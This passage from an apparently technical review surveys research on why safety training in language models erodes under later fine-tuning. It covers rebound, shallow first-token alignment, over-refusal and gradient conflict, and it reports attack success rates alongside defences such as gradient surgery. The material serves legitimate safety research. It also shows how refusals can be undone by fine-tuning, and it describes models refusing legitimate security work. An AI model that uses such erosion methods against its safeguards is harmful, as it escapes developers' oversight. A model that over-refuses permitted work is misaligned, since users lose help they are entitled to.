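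### Does the theorem predict a crossing?

The theorem doesn't account for the order of training because it concerns a model trained on all three datasets at once. The mix in the example is the same whether the refusals or the sums come first. In real fine-tuning, the model usually sees none of its pretraining data again, and the latest data has an extra influence that a joint mix can't represent. The theorem therefore describes how later data dilutes the alignment data, but not how a model forgets when it is trained in stages.

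Even if we accept the theorem, it gives no reason to expect heavier safety training to leave the model worse at predicting refusals after later fine-tuning. If safety training adds 200 refusals to the example instead of 100, the 10 sums lengthen the code for a refusal by 0.0045 bits, slightly less than before. The final code is 1.42 bits long instead of 1.50, so the model with more safety training still predicts refusals better. In the formula, a larger D<sub>a</sub> makes both k and l smaller.

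The spring analogy suggests a steeper fall, since a spring stretched twice as far pulls back twice as hard. But this would not by itself make a heavily trained model fall behind a lightly trained one. Suppose each step of later training removes 40% of a model's remaining lead over its pretrained behaviour. In the first step, a heavily trained model with a lead of 10 points loses 4, and a lightly trained model with a lead of 5 loses 2. The heavily trained model has fallen twice as fast but is still ahead, by 6 points to 3, and it would stay ahead however long the training continued.

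### Training back and training forward

Ji and colleagues tested resistance by comparing how easily a model moves forwards and backwards along its own training path. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on one of three datasets: Alpaca, TruthfulQA (questions that test for common falsehoods) or BeaverTails (answers labelled safe or unsafe). They divided each dataset into thirds and saved a copy of the model after each third. Each copy then answered a set of held-out prompts. They tested the forward direction by training an earlier copy on a later copy's answers, and the backward direction by training the later copy on the earlier one's answers.

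Training a model backwards, from a later copy to an earlier one, gave a lower loss than training it forwards in all 27 comparisons. With Llama2-7B on Alpaca, the loss was 0.1589 from the second copy to the first and 0.2018 from the first to the second. The differences were often much smaller for safety. On BeaverTails, the losses for Llama2-13B between the second and third copies were 0.2320 backwards and 0.2327 forwards, and five of the six gaps for the two Llama 2 models were below 0.01.

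The consistent direction is unlikely to be chance, but it may have little to do with pretraining. None of the copies was the pretrained model. The later copy had already been trained on everything the earlier one had seen, so returning to the earlier answers meant returning to familiar material. The two directions also used different target texts, and the loss partly depends on how predictable a text is. A better test would also train the copies towards a target that is equally far away but in neither direction.

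### Positive examples, then negative ones

In the rebound experiment, Ji and colleagues varied the amount of earlier training. They trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. In one version, the examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews from the IMDb dataset. The models continued each review from its first two to eight tokens, and a classifier measured the share of favourable continuations. The other version used safe and unsafe answers from BeaverTails, and a separate model scored the safety of each reply.

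Models given more positive data scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster when the negative data began and levelled off at a lower point. The team attributes the fast fall to models rebounding quickly when they are far from their pretrained behaviour, and the levelling off to resistance to further change once they get close to it.

They compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters and found a faster early fall and a slower later one in the larger models. They saw the same pattern with more pretraining, using copies of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. They also report elasticity on the film reviews in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and when they replaced SFT on the negative data with a form of preference training. However, larger models may learn faster from the same negative examples, which would produce a similar curve without any pull towards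 pretraining.

A further test on film reviews reversed the order, training the models on negative examples first and positive ones afterwards, and they rebounded in that direction too. So the effect isn't specific to safety or to good behaviour. The models may be drawn back towards their pretraining from either side, but the result also fits a simpler explanation, that any recent training is easy to undo with its opposite.

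Training on opposite sentiments in the two stages could also help explain the crossing. A model trained on 10,000 favourable reviews has already had a lot of practice at writing film reviews, so later training on unfavourable ones mostly has to change the sentiment. A model trained on only 1,000 still has to learn the style as well. This explanation requires neither a spring nor pretraining, but nobody seems to have tested it.

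Opposed data is also close to the worst case in Li and Hiratani's theory of task order. For two tasks with very similar inputs, their formula gives an error of 2.92 on the earlier task if the correct outputs are exactly opposite (r = −1), about twice the error for unrelated outputs. Fine-tuning on mathematics or ordinary instructions would not usually train a model to reverse its answers to harmful requests, so the size of the rebound here is a poor guide to the effect of harmless fine-tuning.

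### Another team's test

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested rebound again with Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They started from base models to avoid any earlier safety training, and taught them basic instruction following with Alpaca. They then trained the models on safe answers to BeaverTails prompts for different lengths of time, and then on unsafe answers. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

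Safety fell quickly to its starting level, however long the safety training had lasted. That confirms a rapid rebound, but the team did not report that longer safety training led to a lower final score. Once the models were trained on deliberately unsafe data, the extra safety training seems to have had no lasting effect on their visible behaviour, good or bad. The two experiments differ in several ways that could matter. Ji and colleagues averaged a safety score, which a few extreme answers can pull down, while Huang and colleagues counted the share of safe replies. They also used safe answers written by a single model, because their models had learned inconsistently from the more varied originals.

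They explain rebound without using the size of the pretraining dataset. In the simplest case, a reply is a single token and learning about one token doesn't affect the others. If S is the probability of a safe reply and η is the learning rate, one step of SFT changes S by approximately

ΔS = η S(1 − S)[D − S n<sub>+</sub> + (1 − S) n<sub>−</sub>]

D is the driving force, which is positive when the new data resembles the model's safe replies more than its unsafe ones. The other two terms in the brackets are the rebound force. The sum of the safe replies' squared probabilities, n<sub>+</sub>, measures how narrow those replies are. It is 1 if the model always refuses with the same token and 0.1 if it chooses equally among ten. n<sub>−</sub> is the same measure for unsafe replies.

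Even in a theory built to explain rebound, a higher safety score does not always mean a steeper fall. If the later data has nothing to do with safety, so that D is about zero, and safe and unsafe replies are equally narrow, S falls whenever it is above 50%. It falls fastest at around 79%, and a model that is safe 80% of the time falls about ten times as fast as one that is safe 99% of the time. If two models differ only in S, the one that starts safer also stays safer under the same fine-tuning, because once it has fallen to the other's starting score, it follows the same path from there. In this equation, heavier safety training could make a model end up less safe than the other if it also made the model's safe replies narrower.

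The formula is a first-order approximation and assumes that how examples influence each other stays fairly stable during training. The full version adds up these influences over every token in a reply. The team could not measure the forces directly in models of this size, and they describe their experiments as checks of consistency with the theory.

### Rebound after harmless data

Huang and colleagues also tested harmless later data. They created four sets of safe answers to the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had used. The narrowest set repeated one sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Another used ten such sentences, a third contained full answers written by Qwen3-8B, and the most varied contained those answers rewritten in ten styles, including poetic and technical ones. The researchers trained models on each set, then fine-tuned them on either unsafe answers or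 the harmless Alpaca data.

Models trained on more varied answers reached higher safety scores and lost safety more slowly than the other models did from the same score. This held whether the later fine-tuning used Alpaca or the unsafe answers. The safer models were therefore more durable, the opposite of what Ji and colleagues found. But the experiment varied the diversity of the safety data, not the amount, and tested the models on the requests they had trained on.

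The experiment by Guo and colleagues comes closer to varying the amount of safety training before fine-tuning on harmless data. After fine-tuning on the same 100 everyday instructions, some of their copies with additional safety training were safer than the released Llama model and others were less safe, so more safety training had no consistent effect.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* extends the idea of elasticity to individual examples. Its hypothesis is that a harmless example pulls a model back towards pretraining when its target answer differs a lot from what the aligned model would write. Such an example has a large gradient, so it changes the weights more. The team fine-tuned two aligned models on each of three sets of 3,000 examples from the 15,000 in Dolly: those with the largest gradients, those with gradients nearest the median, and a random selection.

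| Attack success rate (%) | Before | Largest gradients | Random | Near the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.1 | 18.4 | 12.7 | 5.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 15.1 | 9.8 | 4.9 |

The examples with the largest gradients raised the attack success rate about four times as much in Qwen, and seven times as much in LLaMA, as the same number of examples with gradients near the median. Leaving those examples out worked better than limiting the size of each training step. Over a sequence of four tasks, Qwen's average attack success rate was 10.2% when it trained on the fifth of the data nearest the median, 31.1% when it trained on a random fifth, and 31.2% when the step size was limited.

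It is less certain that the damage is a return to pretraining. The team used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical, to measure how far each model's predictions were from those of its pretrained and aligned versions. After training on the examples with the largest gradients, LLaMA's distance was 0.51 from the pretrained version and 0.14 from the aligned version. After training on examples with gradients near the median, the distances were 0.68 and 0.06. Larger changes in a random direction would probably have taken the model further from both versions, so this is reasonable evidence for some movement back toward pretraining.

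The evidence from the weights is weaker. The team compared each example's gradient with the direction from the aligned weights to the pretrained ones. In parts of the last layer, larger gradients matched that direction slightly better, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41, but the middle layers showed no such link. Training also moves weights against the gradient, so a positive match, as the paper defines it, means a step away from the pretrained weights. Unless the team reversed the sign in its calculations, this result counts against the hypothesis.

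An inspection of 10,000 Dolly examples suggests that short answers are a more ordinary explanation for the large gradients. The examples with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 201.7 for those with the smallest, and many were classification tasks or questions with short factual answers. The aligned models tend to write at length, so they assign a low probability to a one-word answer whatever its subject. Format also mattered in the Llama 2 experiment on task order, but there the losses were largest when the formats matched. The gradient study used each aligned model as released, without varying the amount of safety training, so it can't show whether heavier training makes these examples more damaging.

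### Relearning after a rebound

A model that has returned to its old behaviour may still differ from one that never had the safety training. Huang and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B models whose safety had fallen back to its starting level after unsafe fine-tuning. They measured the average log-probability per token that each model assigned to the safe answers used in the safety training. In one run, it was −1.376 (a typical probability of about 25% per token) for the base model, −1.152 (about 32%) for a model first given 128 steps of safety training, and −1.041 (about 35%) for one first given 1,024 steps. The other two runs gave almost the same results.

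Part of the gap from the base model could come from practice with the BeaverTails prompts, which the unsafe stage also used. The steady rise with longer safety training is harder to explain that way. The elasticity account doesn't fully cover the rise either, because a pull towards pretraining doesn't by itself explain why models with the same safety score retain different amounts of their earlier training.

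When the team trained the models on the safe answers again, those with longer earlier safety training recovered faster, even though they had looked no safer than the others after the unsafe data. The same effect can work against safety. Models that had first learned to give harmful advice, and had then been corrected with good advice, returned to the bad behaviour after only a few steps of renewed training on it.

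## Why can harmless data weaken refusals?

An aligned model sometimes refuses a harmless request. If later training teaches it to answer that request, it may learn to refuse less in general, including when a request is harmful. This explanation depends directly on the earlier safety training, because a model must learn to refuse before it can unlearn it. Other explanations involve the opening words of a reply, the last layers of the network, or the resemblance between the safety data and the later task.

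Most of the experiments behind these explanations start only from aligned models, so they measure how much safety training the models forget. The exception is *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, which also tests models trained without safety data. After harmless fine-tuning, models trained on the full set of safety data were still safer than models trained on none, but some trained on only a small set were less safe.

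### Learning to answer what the model used to refuse

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues use the term "behavioural transition" for the change from a model's response before training to the one it is trained to give. An aligned model refuses to help with fraud, so training it on a harmful answer produces a transition from refusing to complying. If it also refuses the question about stopping a Python process, training it on the ordinary answer produces the same transition, even though the data is harmless.

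The team argues that this transition spreads to harmful requests under two conditions. First, the model's initial behaviour must differ greatly from the target answer. The team measures this gap mainly by how often the model refuses the training requests before fine-tuning. Second, there must be no surface cue that explains the gap. If every refused request has the same odd phrase in the same place, the model can learn to ignore that phrase and keep its other refusals.

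To separate the two conditions, they added safety-related words to harmless instructions, kept the original answers, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the result. They varied how many words they added and whether the words had a fixed position. Then they sent the model 520 harmful requests and counted every reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack.

The clearest comparison uses the same four words in two versions, one with the words scattered and one with them always at the end. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 91% of the instructions with scattered words and 94% with the words at the end. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 69% with scattered words and 5% with the words at the end.

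Neither condition was enough alone. With words in a fixed position, the model initially refused between 64% and 100% of the instructions, but the attack success rate never rose above 17%. With a single scattered word, the model initially refused 33% of the instructions, and the attack success rate ended at 11%. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points are not informative, though the gap between 69% and 5% is.

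*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result from Betley and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it behave badly on unrelated questions, but that the same code had little effect when the data presented it as educational. There too, a cue that gave the behaviour a narrow explanation seems to have stopped it from spreading.

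Wang and colleagues tested the size of the gap more directly by writing the same 100 instructions in four ways and pairing each version with the same answers. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the instructions in the four versions. After fine-tuning, its replies to harmful requests had average harmfulness scores of 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively, on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.00 for the original wording. This experiment also used only one seed, but the steady increase is good evidence for the first condition because the answers were identical.

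The attack success rate overstates the damage. After training on 1,000 reworded instructions, the model gave no refusal phrase in 94% of its replies, but their average harmfulness was 2.82, compared with 4.64 after training on openly harmful answers. Many replies evidently avoided refusing without helping an attacker much.

The team also tried to test whether the direction of the change matters by pairing the same reworded instructions with refusals, which should have left safety intact. It did, but the models also refused 66.5% or 100% of ordinary instructions they hadn't trained on, so the test was uninformative. The experiments therefore haven't fully separated the effect of changing refusals into answers from other effects of the unusual wording.

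Something other than this mechanism must have caused most of the damage in at least one case. Guo and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's attack success rate to 75.4% by fine-tuning it on 100 Alpaca examples. Before any fine-tuning, the model refused only 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so it would have had only about three refusals to unlearn from 100 of them.

In Wang's experiments, ordinary Alpaca data did almost no harm, with an average harmfulness of 1.13. The training method probably explains much of the difference. Wang's team used LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the model. When Guo's team used LoRA with 100 examples, they measured an attack success rate of just 2.4%.

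All of Wang's models started with safety training, so the results show them forgetting it. A model without that training would probably refuse few of the reworded instructions and have little to unlearn, but it would also answer many harmful requests from the beginning.

### Over-refusal and specialist data

If this account is right, a model that refuses too much should lose more safety when a customer trains it on medicine, security or law. Ordinary examples from those fields would contain more requests that the model refuses, so its first response would differ from the target answer more often. This is an inference from the mechanism that nobody seems to have tested directly.

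Reasonable evidence supports this explanation's premises. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) states that safety training often makes models more likely to refuse harmless prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) shows one way this can happen. In an experiment, the researchers trained models on 256 harmful requests and added an explicit refusal to an answer only if the request contained a chosen word, such as "kill" or "drug". The models then became more likely to refuse harmless requests containing that word, while their responses to other requests hardly changed.

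Models sometimes refuse legitimate security work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorized cyber-defence competition and found that models refused 12.2% of the requests. The rate ranged from 6.6% for an open-source model to 19.5% for one focused on safety. Models refused 30.5% of requests with terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them.

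The security data's refusal rate of 12% might be too low to cause much damage. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 1,000 examples and varied the share of reworded instructions. The attack success rate was 4% with none, between 11% and 15% when they made up 10% to 50% of the data, and 72% at 90%. The larger 8B model refused only about a third of such instructions outright. If the smaller model was similar, it would refuse about 17% of a dataset in which half the instructions were reworded. The security data would then fall in the range where the attack success rate rose by roughly 10 points.

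That estimate is rough because the share of refused examples isn't the only factor. Combining 1,000 reworded instructions with 2,000 dialogue summaries produced an attack success rate of 96%, although the reworded instructions were only a third of the data. The absolute number of refused examples may matter too, or ordinary instructions may counteract the effect better than summaries do.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) provides some evidence against the inference. It trains a model to answer harmless prompts that contain typical triggers for refusal, and to refuse harmful prompts in the same training run. Over-refusal fell, and safety still improved. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) also trains on answers to harmless prompts that look like attempts to evade safety training. An 8-billion-parameter model had refused these prompts 17.5% of the time. Learning to answer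 such prompts need not weaken refusals if the model is also trained to refuse harmful ones, but a hospital's or law firm's own data would rarely include examples of those refusals.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that medical fine-tuning made three model families (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) less safe and one (UltraMedical) safer. These models differ in many ways besides over-refusal, so the comparison is weak evidence for or against the inference.

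A direct test would be to fine-tune two models on the same medical or security data, choosing models that refuse harmful requests equally often but differ in how often they refuse harmless ones. Such pairs should be easy to find, because Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two rates.

### The first few tokens of a reply

An older explanation applies even when the later data contains nothing the model would refuse. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of their test requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore become much safer by learning little more than how to begin a refusal. The team also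 found that aligned and base models' predictions for harmful answers differed most in the first few tokens.

Harmless fine-tuning also changes how replies begin. Llama-2-7B-Chat assigns very high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the examples in many task datasets start directly with the answer. Training on these examples therefore produces large gradients at the first tokens, and the team suggests that the resulting changes also disturb the openings of refusals.

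The timing of the damage fits this explanation. On SAMSum, a dataset of dialogues and summaries, the model's attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first 10 training steps, and reached only 25.5% after more than 600. On a dataset that turns questions into database queries, the rate was 13.6% after 10 steps and 14.9% at the end. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) also reports that, in three models, the internal direction associated with refusal shifted most at the beginning of instruction fine-tuning.

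If large early steps cause the damage, smaller ones should prevent it. Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10 steps, which cut the attack success rate after fine-tuning on SAMSum from 23.4% to 3.8% without making the summaries worse. The safety offset account doesn't predict this, because any refusals in the data would still be there to unlearn after the first 10 steps.

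The result doesn't prove that the first tokens are special, since overly large steps could damage any part of a model. The team also tried a training objective that penalizes changes to the first five tokens. Without the gradual start, this objective reduced the attack success rate to 2.0% on the database task but left it at 23.1% after SAMSum. At least for SAMSum, most of the reduction came from the gradual start.

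The team then tested whether deeper safety training lasts longer. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 additional safety examples, half the time teaching it to return to a refusal after the beginning of a harmful answer. To preserve its other behaviour, they mixed in ordinary instructions paired with the model's own answers. This extra training made later harmless fine-tuning much less damaging. After the same SAMSum training, the attack success rate was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model.

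The opposite happened when Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 256 additional safety examples. These are attack success rates after they fine-tuned all the weights on 100 harmless examples:

| Attack success rate (%) | No added safety data | 256 added examples | About 10,000 added examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Alpaca | 75.4 | 85.7 | 59.6 |
| Llama, Dolly | 66.9 | 71.0 | 64.5 |
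| Qwen, Alpaca | 63.6 | 72.4 | 67.5 |
| Qwen, Dolly | 73.6 | 79.6 | 67.8 |

The models with 256 added examples ended up less safe than the released ones in all four comparisons, while those with about 10,000 ended up safer in three. A small amount of extra safety training may therefore do more harm than good, although the deeper version helped. The difference could come from the depth of the training, or from the models and training settings, which also differed between the two studies. Both studies started from models that already had safety training.

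### Recognizing a harmful request without refusing it

Guo and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call broken routing. They argue that after harmless fine-tuning, a model still recognizes harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn this recognition into a refusal. Unlike the other accounts, this one predicts that the recognition should still be detectable inside a model that has stopped refusing.

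The team compared the internal states of the Llama model trained with about 10,000 added safety examples before and after further training on 100 Alpaca examples. They converted the state at each layer into scores for possible next tokens. After the Alpaca training, the scores for refusal tokens still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliant tokens rose earlier and went higher.

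They then copied the state of the last layer, at the first token of the reply, from the intact model into the damaged one. This restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusal and compliance. But only a normalization step and the final conversion into token scores come after that layer, so copying its state should transfer nearly all of the difference between any two such models, wherever the difference arose. The refusal signal in the earlier layers is therefore better evidence for the team's account.

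Starting each reply with "I'm sorry" also lowered the damaged model's attack success rate, from 59.6% to 2.1%. The team reasons that two words can't teach a model about safety, and concludes that the internal representations needed for safety had survived. But the 2024 experiment produced a similar drop in a base model with no safety training. Pretraining alone may teach a model how to continue an apology, so the recovery doesn't show that anything from safety training remained.

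The released Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after training on only 100 Alpaca examples. This drop was smaller than the change in its refusals, but large enough to suggest that the training settings were harsh.

### Similarity between safety data and later data

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues) argues that safety training wears off faster when its examples resemble the later task. The paper's explanation is that similar examples rely on the same internal features, so later training overwrites what the model learned about safety. If this is right, two models that refuse equally often can respond differently to the same fine-tuning because they were trained on different safety examples.

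They trained base models on 52,000 ordinary conversations plus 7,700, 5,000, 1,000 or no safety examples. The sets of 5,000 and 1,000 each came in three versions: the examples most similar to the later task, the least similar, and a random selection. They measured similarity by comparing a model's internal representations of the examples. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or SAMSum and measured the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe reply.

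The models with the least similar safety data ended up safer than those with the most similar in all 18 comparisons on these two harmless tasks, by an average of 6.3 points. But for some models, the versions with the least similar data were already safer before the later fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B gives the cleanest comparison because its versions started almost equally safe, and its gap was 3 to 7 points. The least similar examples also covered a wider range of similarity scores, so greater variety might explain part of the benefit.

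Other work seems to recommend the opposite, that safety data should resemble the later data. *DataRx* (2026) cites studies that link the loss of safety to a mismatch between the two. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) argues mathematically that overlap between them helps, but its argument is about safety examples used during the later fine-tuning. Both findings could be right if safety examples from an earlier stage should differ from the task data, while those mixed into the task data should resemble it.

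### Models that never had safety training

Hsiung and colleagues trained some models without safety examples. These models are close to the ideal comparison for this subject because they had the same instruction training and later fine-tuning as the others. The table shows how often the models gave unsafe replies after the later fine-tuning.

| Unsafe replies (%) | Alpaca, no safety data | Alpaca, full safety data | SAMSum, no safety data | SAMSum, full safety data |
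|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 55.3 | 32.3 | 55.7 | 29.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 49.7 | 38.0 | 85.0 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.3 | 65.7 | 75.0 | 71.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.3 | 63.0 | 85.0 | 52.3 |
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 76.0 | 71.3 | 63.7 | 46.0 |

Models trained on the full set of safety data ended up safer than those trained on none in all 10 comparisons, by an average of 17.7 points. How much safety training a model forgets is, alone, a poor guide to how safe it ends up. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama-2-13B's unsafe replies rose from 9.0% to 38.0% with the full safety data, and fell from 71.0% to 49.7% without any. The safety-trained version was still 11.7 points safer.

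Safety training did not make the models worse at summarizing either. In the four models where the team measured this, SAMSum scores were higher with the full safety data than without it, by 10.8 points in Llama-2-7B and by 1.3 to 1.6 points in the others.

Models trained on the smaller safety sets sometimes ended up less safe than models trained on no safety examples. This happened in 10 of 24 comparisons for sets of 1,000 examples and in 5 of 30 for sets of 5,000. The largest gap was in Gemma-2-2B after SAMSum, where the model trained on the 1,000 most similar safety examples gave unsafe replies to 88.3% of harmful requests, compared with 75.0% for the model trained on none. Before the later fine-tuning, models with this kind of safety set had been much safer, averaging 41.7% unsafe replies compared with 70.3%, so the fine-tuning more than erased this advantage.

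These reversals may be partly chance. Ten of the 15 come from just two cases, Llama-2-13B on Alpaca and Gemma-2-2B on SAMSum. In each case, the team compared all the safety-trained models with the same model trained without safety data, and the paper gives one result per combination. If that model happened to be unusually safe, safety training would look harmful in every comparison. Repeating the runs without safety data would test this and take little compute.

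There is also a hint that earlier safety training can make a model harder to make safe again. The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 100 harmless instructions that ask for lists, which were especially damaging. The first-token account would predict this too, since the answers often start directly with "1.". The model with the full safety data gave 69.7% unsafe replies, compared with 79.0% for the one without.

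Mixing safety examples into the list data reversed that order. The model without earlier safety training gave 54.7% unsafe replies, while the safety-trained versions gave between 58.7% and 73.3%. With another method, which ties safe answers to a secret prompt, the rate was 14.0% for the model without earlier safety training and between 53.7% and 64.0% for the safety-trained versions. One possible reason is that a model that already predicts refusals well learns little from a few more examples.

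The same two methods gave the opposite result on the larger harmless datasets. With ordinary safety examples mixed into SAMSum, unsafe replies fell to 2.7% in the model with the full safety data and to 17.7% in the model without it. The reversal on the list data comes from one model and a very small dataset, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

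## Do safety and task training pull the weights in opposite directions?

Safety and task training sometimes pull the weights in opposite directions, but how often depends on the training data and how researchers measure safety. Refusal rates can fall sharply even after training on examples that pull against safety as little as possible, so direct opposition doesn't fully explain the problem. When researchers removed the part of each update that opposed safety, models stayed much safer and usually lost little accuracy, though much of this evidence comes from training data with harmful examples mixed in.

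### Gradient surgery

The gradients of the task error and the safety error, g<sub>t</sub> and g<sub>s</sub>, conflict when their inner product is negative. The cosine of the angle between them measures how strong the conflict is. It equals the inner product divided by the product of their lengths, and runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite directions).

Gradient surgery removes the part of the task gradient that opposes safety. Whenever the inner product is negative, it replaces g<sub>t</sub> with

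g<sub>t</sub>′ = g<sub>t</sub> − [(g<sub>t</sub> · g<sub>s</sub>) / ‖g<sub>s</sub>‖<sup>2</sup>] g<sub>s</sub>

Suppose a model has two weights, with a task gradient of (3, 1) and a safety gradient of (−1, 2). Their inner product is −3 + 2 = −1, so the two gradients conflict. The squared length of the safety gradient is 5, so the formula adds a fifth of it to the task gradient, giving (2.8, 1.4). The result is perpendicular to the safety gradient (−2.8 + 2.8 = 0), so a small step along it leaves the safety error unchanged. The task still improves at 98% of its original rate (9.8 instead of 10).

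In general, the task keeps a fraction 1 − cos<sup>2</sup> of its progress after surgery. The cosine in the example is −0.14, but even at −0.5 the task would keep 75% of its progress, so surgery removes much of it only when the gradients are close to opposite. These results hold only for very small steps.

Yu and colleagues introduced gradient surgery in 2020 for multi-task learning, in which one model learns several tasks at once. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* had used a similar projection in 2017 to protect earlier tasks while a model learned new ones.

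### How often do the gradients conflict?

In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine between task and safety gradients for training data with different shares of harmful examples. It was 0.02 when all the data was harmless, −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful, and −0.16 when all of them were. Even in the last case, removing the conflict would reduce the task's progress per small step by less than 3%. The gradients could still conflict at individual steps when the cosine for a whole dataset is near zero.

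Conflict appeared more common in *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports conflict in "a large fraction" of steps when training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SST2, a harmless task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Two unrelated gradients would conflict about half the time by chance, so that description is weak evidence of real opposition. The safety objective was also unusually demanding, because it required the model to refuse even with its most safety-related neurons switched off.

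*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found that safety and task gradients often oppose each other. They report that safety gradients occupy only a few directions while task gradients spread over many, and that a single example is enough to estimate the main safety direction. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) likewise found that one refusal example produced nearly the same gradient as a whole batch.

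Guo and colleagues tested whether conflict is necessary for the damage by selecting Alpaca examples with little conflict. They ranked examples by how similar their gradients were to the gradient from openly harmful data, then trained on the 100 least similar. They also tried a second selection method from earlier research.

| Attack success rate (%) | Random 100 | Low conflict, first method | Low conflict, second method |
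|---|---|---|---|
| Released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| With 256 added safety examples | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| With about 10,000 added | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Low-conflict examples did less damage than random ones in five of the six comparisons, by up to 29 points, but the attack success rate never fell below 52%. Conflict therefore seems to worsen the damage without being necessary for it. The test is imperfect because an example that looks unlike harmful data may not agree with the safety gradient. A ranking made before training would also miss any conflicts that develop during it.

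### The cost of removing the conflict

Yi and colleagues tested gradient surgery (SafeGrad) on 1,000 training examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful. At each step, they computed a safety gradient from a separate set of 100 safety examples, removed any part of the task gradient that opposed it, and added the safety gradient to the update. The tasks were SST2, AGNews (sorting news by topic) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table gives averages across the five proportions of harmful data, with ordinary fine-tuning before each arrow and SafeGrad after it.

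| Model and task | Unsafe replies (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, SST2 | 49.4 → 4.0 | 94.3 → 93.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B, AGNews | 42.0 → 3.9 | 86.7 → 85.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, GSM8K | 33.2 → 3.8 | 60.0 → 66.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, SST2 | 53.1 → 2.9 | 94.7 → 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SST2 | 45.5 → 5.8 | 95.3 → 95.0 |

Accuracy fell by less than a point in four cases and rose by 6 points in mathematics. But in one comparison, the method used nearly four times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

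Gradient surgery explains only part of these safety scores. SafeGrad also trains the model to keep its original predictions on harmful requests, which works better than training on fixed refusals. When a fifth of the SST2 data was harmful, 4.4% of Gemma's replies were unsafe with this objective, compared with 11.7% using surgery and ordinary refusal training. Simply mixing the 100 safety examples into the task data resulted in 32.7% unsafe replies.

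Even the gap between 11.7% and 32.7% may come from the greater weight SafeGrad gives to safety data rather than from surgery. The mixed-in examples made up only about 9% of the training data, whereas SafeGrad computes the safety gradient on a separate batch and adds it at full weight at every step. Surgery also effectively increases that weight. In the two-weight example, the final update is (2.8, 1.4) + (−1, 2) = (1.8, 3.4), which equals the original task gradient plus 1.2 times the safety gradient. A fairer comparison would test SafeGrad against training that uses the same separate safety batches with a fixed weight and no surgery.

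NeuronGuard gives a better idea of how much a defence can lower accuracy on harmless tasks. Gao and colleagues trained three models on each of four ordinary tasks, using 2,000 examples per task, and averaged the results over 10 seeds. Accuracy was lower with the defence in all 12 combinations of model and task, by 2.9 points on average. The largest drop was from 65% to 58%, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K. But the defence also reduced the success rates of five kinds of manipulated prompt against the Llama model trained on SST2, from between 15% and 35% to at most 1%.

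When the safety and task gradients conflict, NeuronGuard corrects one at random, so that it doesn't always compromise the same goal. The team reports that leaving out the projection, or any other component, made either safety or accuracy worse. But the 2.9-point loss comes from the whole method, including the training with neurons switched off, so it can't be attributed to removing the conflict.

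The same idea can protect general skills during safety training. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute gradients on small sets of general-skill examples and remove from each safety update any component that lies in the space those gradients span. Unlike gradient surgery, this also removes components that would have helped those skills. After SFT followed by preference training, the method raised the average gain across their safety and capability tests from 34.0% to 42.7% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.7% to 33.0% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They consider gradient interference only one of several reasons that safety training can reduce other skills.

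### Updates that start out harmless

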